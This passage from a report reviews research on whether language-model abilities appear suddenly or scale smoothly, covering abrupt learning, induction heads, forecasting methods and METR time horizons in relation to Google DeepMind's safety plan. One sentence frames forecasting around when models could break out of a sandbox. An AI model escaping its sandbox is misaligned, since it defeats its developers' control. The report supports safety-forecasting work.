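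All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the counting task, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The Mary and John task was harder, and models about the size of GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) often finished training without learning it.

In each case the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump can't be a metric artifact. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so "sudden" here means within about 0.7% of training, or roughly 2 billion tokens.

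However, each result comes from a single prompt. When the researchers tried several prompts for the same skill, the jumps came at different times. A test with hundreds of prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise, even for one basic skill.

### Attention heads and the patching test

A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights set how much information it copies from each. Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without a skill to the first with it. Some heads had changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to following a recognisable pattern. On the counting task, one head now focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy, and the model needed both heads.

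The researchers then reran the earlier checkpoint with attention weights from the later one. Replacing the weights in 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance, so the model showed the skill one checkpoint early.

This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked only the right attention patterns. Patching is less useful as a warning method, because the researchers needed the later checkpoint to know what to patch. They also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the two checkpoints are so close together that it isn't surprising the earlier one already had everything else it needed. Still, a model can evidently be one small internal change away from a skill that barely shows in its answers.

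Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right attention pattern. In one, a parity task, each output bit depends on whether a particular set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. With sets of 8 bits out of 16, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. The other task has a much simpler pattern, but lengthening the input was enough to make learning fail, and the same nudge fixed it. Most of the delay apparently came from finding which parts of the input to attend to.

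A better search method could therefore produce a sudden gain with very little extra computation. MLP-Mixer, a design that replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer, but it did worse on the other task.

### Two groups of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues had already shown the role of chance. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, because highly successful runs appeared abruptly once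 the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

Developers usually train only one model at each size, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the chance that a run learns some skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A developer that trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. It has a 39% chance of seeing the skill appear and then vanish in a larger model. In the remaining 8% of cases, all four models fail or all four succeed.

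Zhao and colleagues also studied MMLU, the broad benchmark on which Gopher's and Chinchilla's scores had jumped. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it could not give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or above the guessing rate of 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached the second group.

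The loss on MMLU questions also split into two groups, while the loss on the training text was spread smoothly around a single peak. Much of the apparent jump on a very broad test can therefore come from one skill, answering in the required format. But these models had been damaged and were relearning, so the experiment shows only what might have happened with Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Induction heads and grokking

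The best-known sudden change in training affected far more than one narrow skill. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) analysed 34 transformers. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If an unusual surname has already appeared in a text and its first half appears again, the head helps the model complete it.

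To measure how well a model uses earlier text, the researchers compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower on the later token. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 lower, and the difference stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't form these heads and showed no such jump, but they did show it when the researchers changed the design so that a single layer was enough. Removing the heads from small models also took away much of the benefit of earlier text, though for large models the evidence is only correlational.

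This change was broad enough to cause a bump in the overall loss curve despite the averaging. Olsson and colleagues point out that something like the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on that curve. In large models, the broader change came only 1–2% of the way through training, so it did not cause a jump between finished models. Every model with more than one layer ended up with about the same benefit, whatever its size.

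Other changes don't show up in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked a model of 3.6 million parameters as it learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around epochs 230–250 of 600 (an epoch is usually one pass through the training data), the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words began to rise from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The pattern held across five seeds, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

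The transition may be less sharp than it sounds. The vocabulary of correct words kept growing unusually fast until about epoch 400. The model also always chose the most probable next character, so a small shift in probabilities could change which character it picked and alter the text a lot.

Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this kind of abrupt learning from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In abrupt learning, the loss on the training data drops suddenly. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples, so its training loss is close to zero while it still only guesses on new ones. After many more passes through the same data, it suddenly gets the new ones right as well. Tracking the training loss separately for each skill could reveal abrupt learning, but detecting grokking also requires testing the model on examples it has never seen.

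### The quantization model: a smooth curve made of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how sudden learning and smooth scaling laws can coexist. It has three assumptions:

1. Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, or "quanta", each of which a model has either learned or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
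3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. The k-th quantum is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

Suppose each missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss on every token that needs it. A model that has learned n quanta then has an excess loss (the part further learning could remove) equal to that amount times the combined frequency of the quanta it lacks. This sum is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many quanta, and the excess loss follows a power law in model size.

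The arithmetic is easiest with α = 1. The second skill is then needed a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. If a missing skill adds 1 to the loss on each token that needs it, the totals are:

| Skills learned | Excess loss | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

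Every tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the excess loss by a factor of six or seven at first and then by almost exactly ten, so on a logarithmic plot the points soon form a straight line. When the model learns the 101st skill, a test of that skill alone shows it going from absent to complete, while the already very small excess loss falls by only 1%. The model also explains why rare skills need more training text. If a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the 100th skill needs a hundred times as much text as the 10th, because it comes up a hundredth as often.

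Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, yet the average loss followed a power law. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) used 64 such tasks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* and found that the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

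The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 from the loss of Pythia models, which implies that the frequencies fall as k to the power −1.08. When they grouped tokens that seemed to use the same skill, the group sizes fell with a power of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it. On most individual tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than dropping sharply at one. They suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

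*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) favours the view that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. By contrast, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training and found frequent breakthroughs that did not show in the overall loss. Both accounts predict a smooth curve for broad averages, so the difference hardly matters there. But there would be more warning of a single dangerous skill if models learned it gradually.

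### When the steps do not average out

The quantization model treats skills as independent, and Michaud and colleagues list this among its limitations. Real tasks usually need several skills at once. If a benchmark were built on 100 skills, and each question needed all of a random five, a model's score would be roughly the share of skills it had learned, raised to the fifth power. The same arithmetic applies to a five-token answer scored by exact match.

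| Skills learned, out of 100 | Score if each question needs one skill | Score if each question needs five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 80 | 80% | 32% |
| 90 | 90% | 58% |
| 95 | 95% | 77% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The second score stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply in every subject at once. Needing several skills makes the curve steeper, but it doesn't create a jump, because no single skill adds more than 5 points.

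The score jumps only if the questions have something in common. Suppose every question also needs one further skill, such as answering in the right format. The score is then zero until the model learns that skill. The jump is larger if the model learns it later. The score goes from zero to 32% in one step if the model already has 80 of the other skills, and to 77% if it has 95.

Experiments confirm that networks can depend on earlier skills in this way. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to compute the parity of 16 bits. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each covering four of those bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task. Without the easier tasks, none of 40 did. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of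 text first. In a similar experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network began to learn a combined task right after it had perfected the two tasks that made it up.

Skills can also form together without an obvious shared component. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes how BERT, an older language model, improved simultaneously at predicting words from short and long contexts, while a modified version improved at one context length after another. The researchers warn that BERT's gains may look simultaneous partly because they had fewer checkpoints from that part of training.

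These findings bear on the third of Google DeepMind's tolerances, that sudden gains must not be too general. The averaging argument supports it as long as skills are numerous and arrive separately. Induction heads are the clearest counterexample, but they formed so early that the model could do little else at the time. In a theory by Minniti and colleagues, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is needed in the training data. Skills that many others rely on come up often, so networks should usually learn them early.

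The exceptions are skills that are widely useful but very hard to learn, and skills that matter a great deal in practice but are rare in the training data. Recovering from one's own mistakes over days of work could be both, since people seldom write down every step. A model would learn such a skill late, after most others, and could then improve at many kinds of task at once. Nobody has shown that this happens between one finished model and the next, but the averaging argument doesn't rule it out.

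In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models. The models mostly learned combined tasks, such as putting a verb into its -ing form and then into capitals, after they had learned the parts. Testing a model on each part of a dangerous task should therefore give some warning. If the model can do all the parts, its developer has reason to expect that it will learn the whole task, even without knowing when.

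### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones and tested very simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated capabilities. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on ordinary language.

Liu and colleagues went furthest in scale, studying models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, even those trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (identical orders would give 1). This is compatible with random timing, because each of the 91 tasks can shift a little without changing the overall order much. But the agreement held only when the researchers defined success as reaching a fixed accuracy. They also checked each model only about every 20 billion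 tokens, so the whole change that Olsson and colleagues observed would fit between two checks.

Small models may also exaggerate how erratic learning is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the settings researchers choose before training, such as how far each update changes the model. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some very small models may therefore fail to learn a skill because their settings were poorly chosen. Lourie and colleagues measured loss rather than individual skills, though, and warn that extrapolating even loss to larger models compounds small errors.

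In the experiments with many seeds, larger models usually learned a given skill more reliably, but not always. On another counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which wider models had lower average accuracy, apparently because fewer runs succeeded. Even where size helps, chance may still affect whether a frontier model learns the hardest skills within its reach, as it did for the smallest Pythia models on counting, where some runs succeeded and others failed. Testing this would require repeating the largest training runs many times, which Zhao and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive.

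## Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

Google DeepMind's plan relies on extrapolation, so the continuity premise is useful to developers only if extrapolation works. Researchers test this by fitting a curve to small models' results and comparing its prediction with a larger model's result. The forecast can be judged by its error and its lead, which is how many times more compute the larger model took than the models behind the forecast. Forecasts of loss and average scores do fairly well on both measures. Forecasts of a single ability are much worse, especially if the small models can't do the task at all, though newer methods have improved them.

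### Loss and average scores

Loss is the easiest thing to forecast. The Marin Project built Delphi, a suite of open language models, partly to test such forecasts. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the suite has 81 small training runs for fitting a formula and 7 large ones for checking it, and the largest took about 300 times as much compute as any of the small ones. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's forecast of the loss in the large runs was off by 0.018 on average, which means it misjudged the typical probability of the right token by less than 2%. The choice of formula matters even for loss, since a standard one fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149, or about 16%.

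Forecasts also depend on how carefully the small models are tuned. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

For benchmark scores, Shah and colleagues rely on three studies from 2024. Owen found that overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU are predictable across a tenfold increase in compute, with an error of up to 20 percentage points. This is a loose standard, since 20 points is more than GPT-4's whole improvement over GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

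Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did much better by forecasting in two steps. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One curve gave them loss from compute, and another gave the average share of wrong answers from loss:

average error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and the researchers fit ε, k and γ to the data. Each further cut in loss removes more wrong answers than the last. They predicted the largest model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs that together took about a twentieth of that model's compute.

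Their forecasts for single tasks were far less accurate. The table gives the gap between forecast and result as a percentage of the result, so a 10% gap would mean forecasting 44% wrong answers for a model that got 40% wrong.

| Training data | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBook QA (science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | Average of 17 tasks |
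|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecast of the average is also more fragile than the last column suggests. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the RedPajama error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. By their compute figures, the forecast then had to extrapolate across about a 240-fold increase in compute, rather than about 20-fold. They also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 or more points above chance. This excluded the abilities that appear only in larger models, which a safety team would most want to forecast, although the researchers report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results.

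Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 existing models from 21 families. They analysed the models' scores on eight benchmarks using principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying ones. The first component, roughly a weighted average of the eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Shah and colleagues point out that this holds across five orders of magnitude and take it as a sign that something like general competence scales smoothly.

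Ruan and colleagues also re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on the plot, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. The researchers could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where scores would start to rise sharply. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They tested the predictions on models that included the 70-billion-parameter version, which took ten times as much compute to train.

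These forecasts were much worse when Ruan and colleagues used compute alone. Their method uses a larger model's known scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on a different test. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would have to forecast the ordinary scores first, which adds a source of error. The same approach predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger models. Developers can therefore predict the benefit of a known technique, but this doesn't help them predict the discovery of a new one.

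### Why single tasks are harder

Larger models' performance is hard to forecast partly because of how researchers score multiple-choice questions, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They examined each step of the scoring for five model families on twelve benchmarks. The first step takes the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of this probability tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The next step compares the right answer only with the other options offered, which lowers that share to about 40%. Marking the model right or wrong according to its most probable option lowers the share further.

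Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but wrongly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. These can differ by several orders of magnitude between cases where the right option is equally probable. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because each result depends on the most probable wrong option, which is hard to infer from the average probability of wrong options.

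The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's apparent jumps in the 2023 mirage paper, but it did not help with forecasting here because it too depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. So a metric can make a curve smoother without making it much easier to forecast.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from the experiments by Gadre and colleagues to see how common such trouble is. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The precise forecast of the 17-task average came from the same experiments.

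Whether a task shows a regular trend can also depend on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in those experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's experiments, which differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. The second group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular over a wider range, so 39% may be too low. Even if the true share of regular tasks were twice as high, a developer would still need to know in advance whether the ability it worries about is one of them.

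### Measuring abilities before they are visible

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores zero on a task, because there is no trend to extend. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It avoided this situation by using only problems that the smaller models could solve at least occasionally.

One remedy is to give the model many more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a procedure called PassUntil, in which researchers sample answers to each problem until one or two pass, then estimate the success rate from the number of attempts. This can reveal a measurable trend where performance had looked flat, but rarer successes take more attempts to find.

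That is affordable for short sums but not for the long tasks that matter most to safety. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one attempt by a frontier model at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises at $3,000–5,000. At that price, detecting an ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts would cost $3–5 million.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a cheaper signal. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. Their forecast has four steps:

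1. Collect checkpoints of a model that all score near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit a curve, E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, in which D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are constants.
4. Read off the curve at the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

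Using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted this point to within 0.1 in loss on all four benchmarks they tried. The lead was 4.3-fold on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on CoLA (which asks whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the late rise remained when they scored models by the probability of the right answer, so it was not just an artifact of all-or-nothing marking.

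An error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. This follows from the researchers' conversion for Llama 2, in which lowering the loss by 0.15 takes an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. The 325-billion figure comes from their forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that all three Llama 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about that size, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction.

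Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. Fine-tuning also needs training examples, so forecasting a dangerous ability this way requires building a dataset that teaches it.

### Forecasts with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier instead of improving the model. They gave hints in three ways:

- *Truncation:* the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution.
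- *Masking:* the prompt includes the whole solution, with a random share of the words blanked out.
- *Logit mixing:* a stronger model influences every token of the answer. For each possible next token, the researchers take the weak model's score and add H times the stronger model's score, where H is the strength of the hint.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even for models that scored close to zero without one. For example, every Delphi model below 10²² operations scored close to zero on GSM8K, but with half the words of the solution visible, all those from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. A stronger hint also had much the same effect as a larger model, which allowed the researchers to describe both with one formula:

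accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · sigmoid(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, F is the floor for the weakest models, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. The researchers fit these limits and the three β values to the small models' scores at every hint level. They then set H to zero and C to the logarithm of the larger model's compute to forecast its score on the original test.

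With logit mixing, a law fitted to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³-operation model, which used a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models of up to 10²² operations were included. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including competition mathematics and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The ordinary curve can be badly wrong when fitted to very few models. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

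Much of this accuracy came from repeating the small training runs. The Delphi forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points with three seeds at most compute levels, compared with 10.2 points with one seed at each level. Developers would have to pay for similar extra runs to get forecasts this accurate.

The thousandfold lead comes from one benchmark and one family of models, the largest of which used about a twenty-fifth as much compute as the largest PaLM model from 2022. The main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution for every problem, which may not exist for tasks beyond current models. The researchers did not try the method on safety evaluations, though they consider this especially worthwhile.

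### Predicting agents from base models

Some abilities become usable only after post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into an assistant or agent. Base models almost never complete long programming tasks, for example, because they can't reliably issue the commands that operate the tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this programming ability in base models.

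The study replayed successful runs by frontier models and ran each task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The study then gave a base model everything before this step and measured three things: the probability the model assigns to the successful action, how often it picks that action when the other three options fail the tests, and how often at least one of its own 32 attempts passes.

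They compared the results for ten base models with the scores of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The rank correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.964, where 1 would mean an identical order. For HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, the correlation was −0.394, so a high HumanEval score did not predict a high score on SWE-bench Verified. The best existing benchmark reached 0.830, but with only ten models, the difference between that and 0.867 means little.

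The poor result for HumanEval also casts some doubt on forecasts that rely on relationships between benchmark scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, using a formula that gave HumanEval a large weight. The two studies used different models and agent tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a relationship that holds for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

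Yu and colleagues predict which base models will become better agents after post-training. They don't predict the agents' scores or anything about larger models, so their method doesn't give warning from models trained with less compute. A developer can use it to get warning before post-training starts, but it needs successful runs from a more capable agent. This makes it more useful to a developer that is catching up than to the first one to reach a new ability.

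### How much warning this gives

If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a fourfold lead in compute amounts to about a year. Snell and colleagues achieved leads equivalent to between six months and a year. A 20-fold lead would amount to about two years, and a thousandfold lead to about five. Better training methods would shorten all of these times, because developers would need less compute to reach the same ability.

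Most of these results are retrospective. The researchers already had the larger model's score and left it out of the fit, so they could have unintentionally settled on a formula or a set of tasks that happened to work. Few published forecasts for models near the frontier were made before the models' scores were known. OpenAI registered its coding forecast for GPT-4 before training had finished. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of the time. The curves predicted the new models' scores on the supposedly emergent tasks well, but the predictions relied on those models' scores on other benchmarks. The check therefore tested whether abilities rise together, not whether compute alone predicts them.

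The good forecasts of averages support Google DeepMind's claim that general capabilities scale predictably. The poor forecasts for single tasks don't refute it, because a forecast can fail even if the model's ability doesn't jump. The ordinary curve missed Delphi's GSM8K score by 13 points, yet the tests with hints suggest that the models had been improving steadily. Besides continuity, the plan also depends on timing. To strengthen a sandbox in time, a developer has to know roughly when models will be able to break out of it, and even an accurate forecast of average scores doesn't provide that date. None of these studies tested its method on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

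These forecasts also mostly extrapolate within a family of models that share a training recipe. Snell and colleagues caution that their predictions may not hold for models with a different architecture or training method. None of the formulas has a term for research effort, which the continuity premise counts as an input.

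## Task-length trends: METR's time horizons

A formula fitted to one family of models is little help in tracking progress from one training recipe to the next, so researchers usually plot the performance of each period's best models against their release dates. The best-known plot comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It shows the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster in recent years. That is decent evidence against very large jumps over time in software work, but weaker evidence for Google DeepMind's premise, because the plot leaves out inputs.

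### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take from a minute to about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. The last seven are open-ended problems in machine learning research that take about 8 hours each.

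The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours.
2. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and use tools, attempts the same tasks. A program marks the results.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that links its chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
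4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The formula closely resembles the one behind capability indices, but it uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty, so the horizon is in minutes or hours.

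Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were about five times shorter than 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. With that slope, its chances would be:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% |
| 10 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 10 minutes | 20% |
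| 8 hours 20 minutes | 12% |

The curve falls gently, but it averages over tasks that a model may do very well or very badly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. More generally, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

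The time horizon is an average, so it can rise steadily while individual tasks switch from certain failure to certain success. It therefore can't show whether a jump in capability is larger than Google DeepMind's limit.

Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so the time horizon is also not the length of time a model can work alone. People can't safely hand over every task shorter than the time horizon either. One of the 2025 paper's main authors points out in a note for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

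### Doubling times from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% time horizon followed a similar trend. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, though the researchers noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the seven-month trend continued, the 50% time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

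In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. On this suite, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period but about every 131 days since 2023. Many researchers attribute the faster growth to reasoning models.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), reported results on a broader set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

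| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval, where given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | |

These values come from different versions of the suite, so small differences between them mean little. The last value is also second-hand, since Faisal takes it from the news site The Information.

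The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on those that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

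The trend therefore describes a particular kind of work. METR's January note reports that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. If horizons double every seven months, these tasks lag by about three to four years. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so the lag need not mean slower progress. But different abilities reach the same level at very different times, which somewhat eases the worry that all of them will jump at once.

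### Two forecasters, surprised in opposite directions

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he now thought very fast progress was less likely. He had considered it plausible that the best models would reach a time horizon of 8 hours by then, because developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning and several had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The best models reached a little over 2 hours.

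Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. He thought the last figure might reflect a one-time gain from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that spring, followed by ordinary progress. He saw no very large jump despite the large increases in spending. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, and he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

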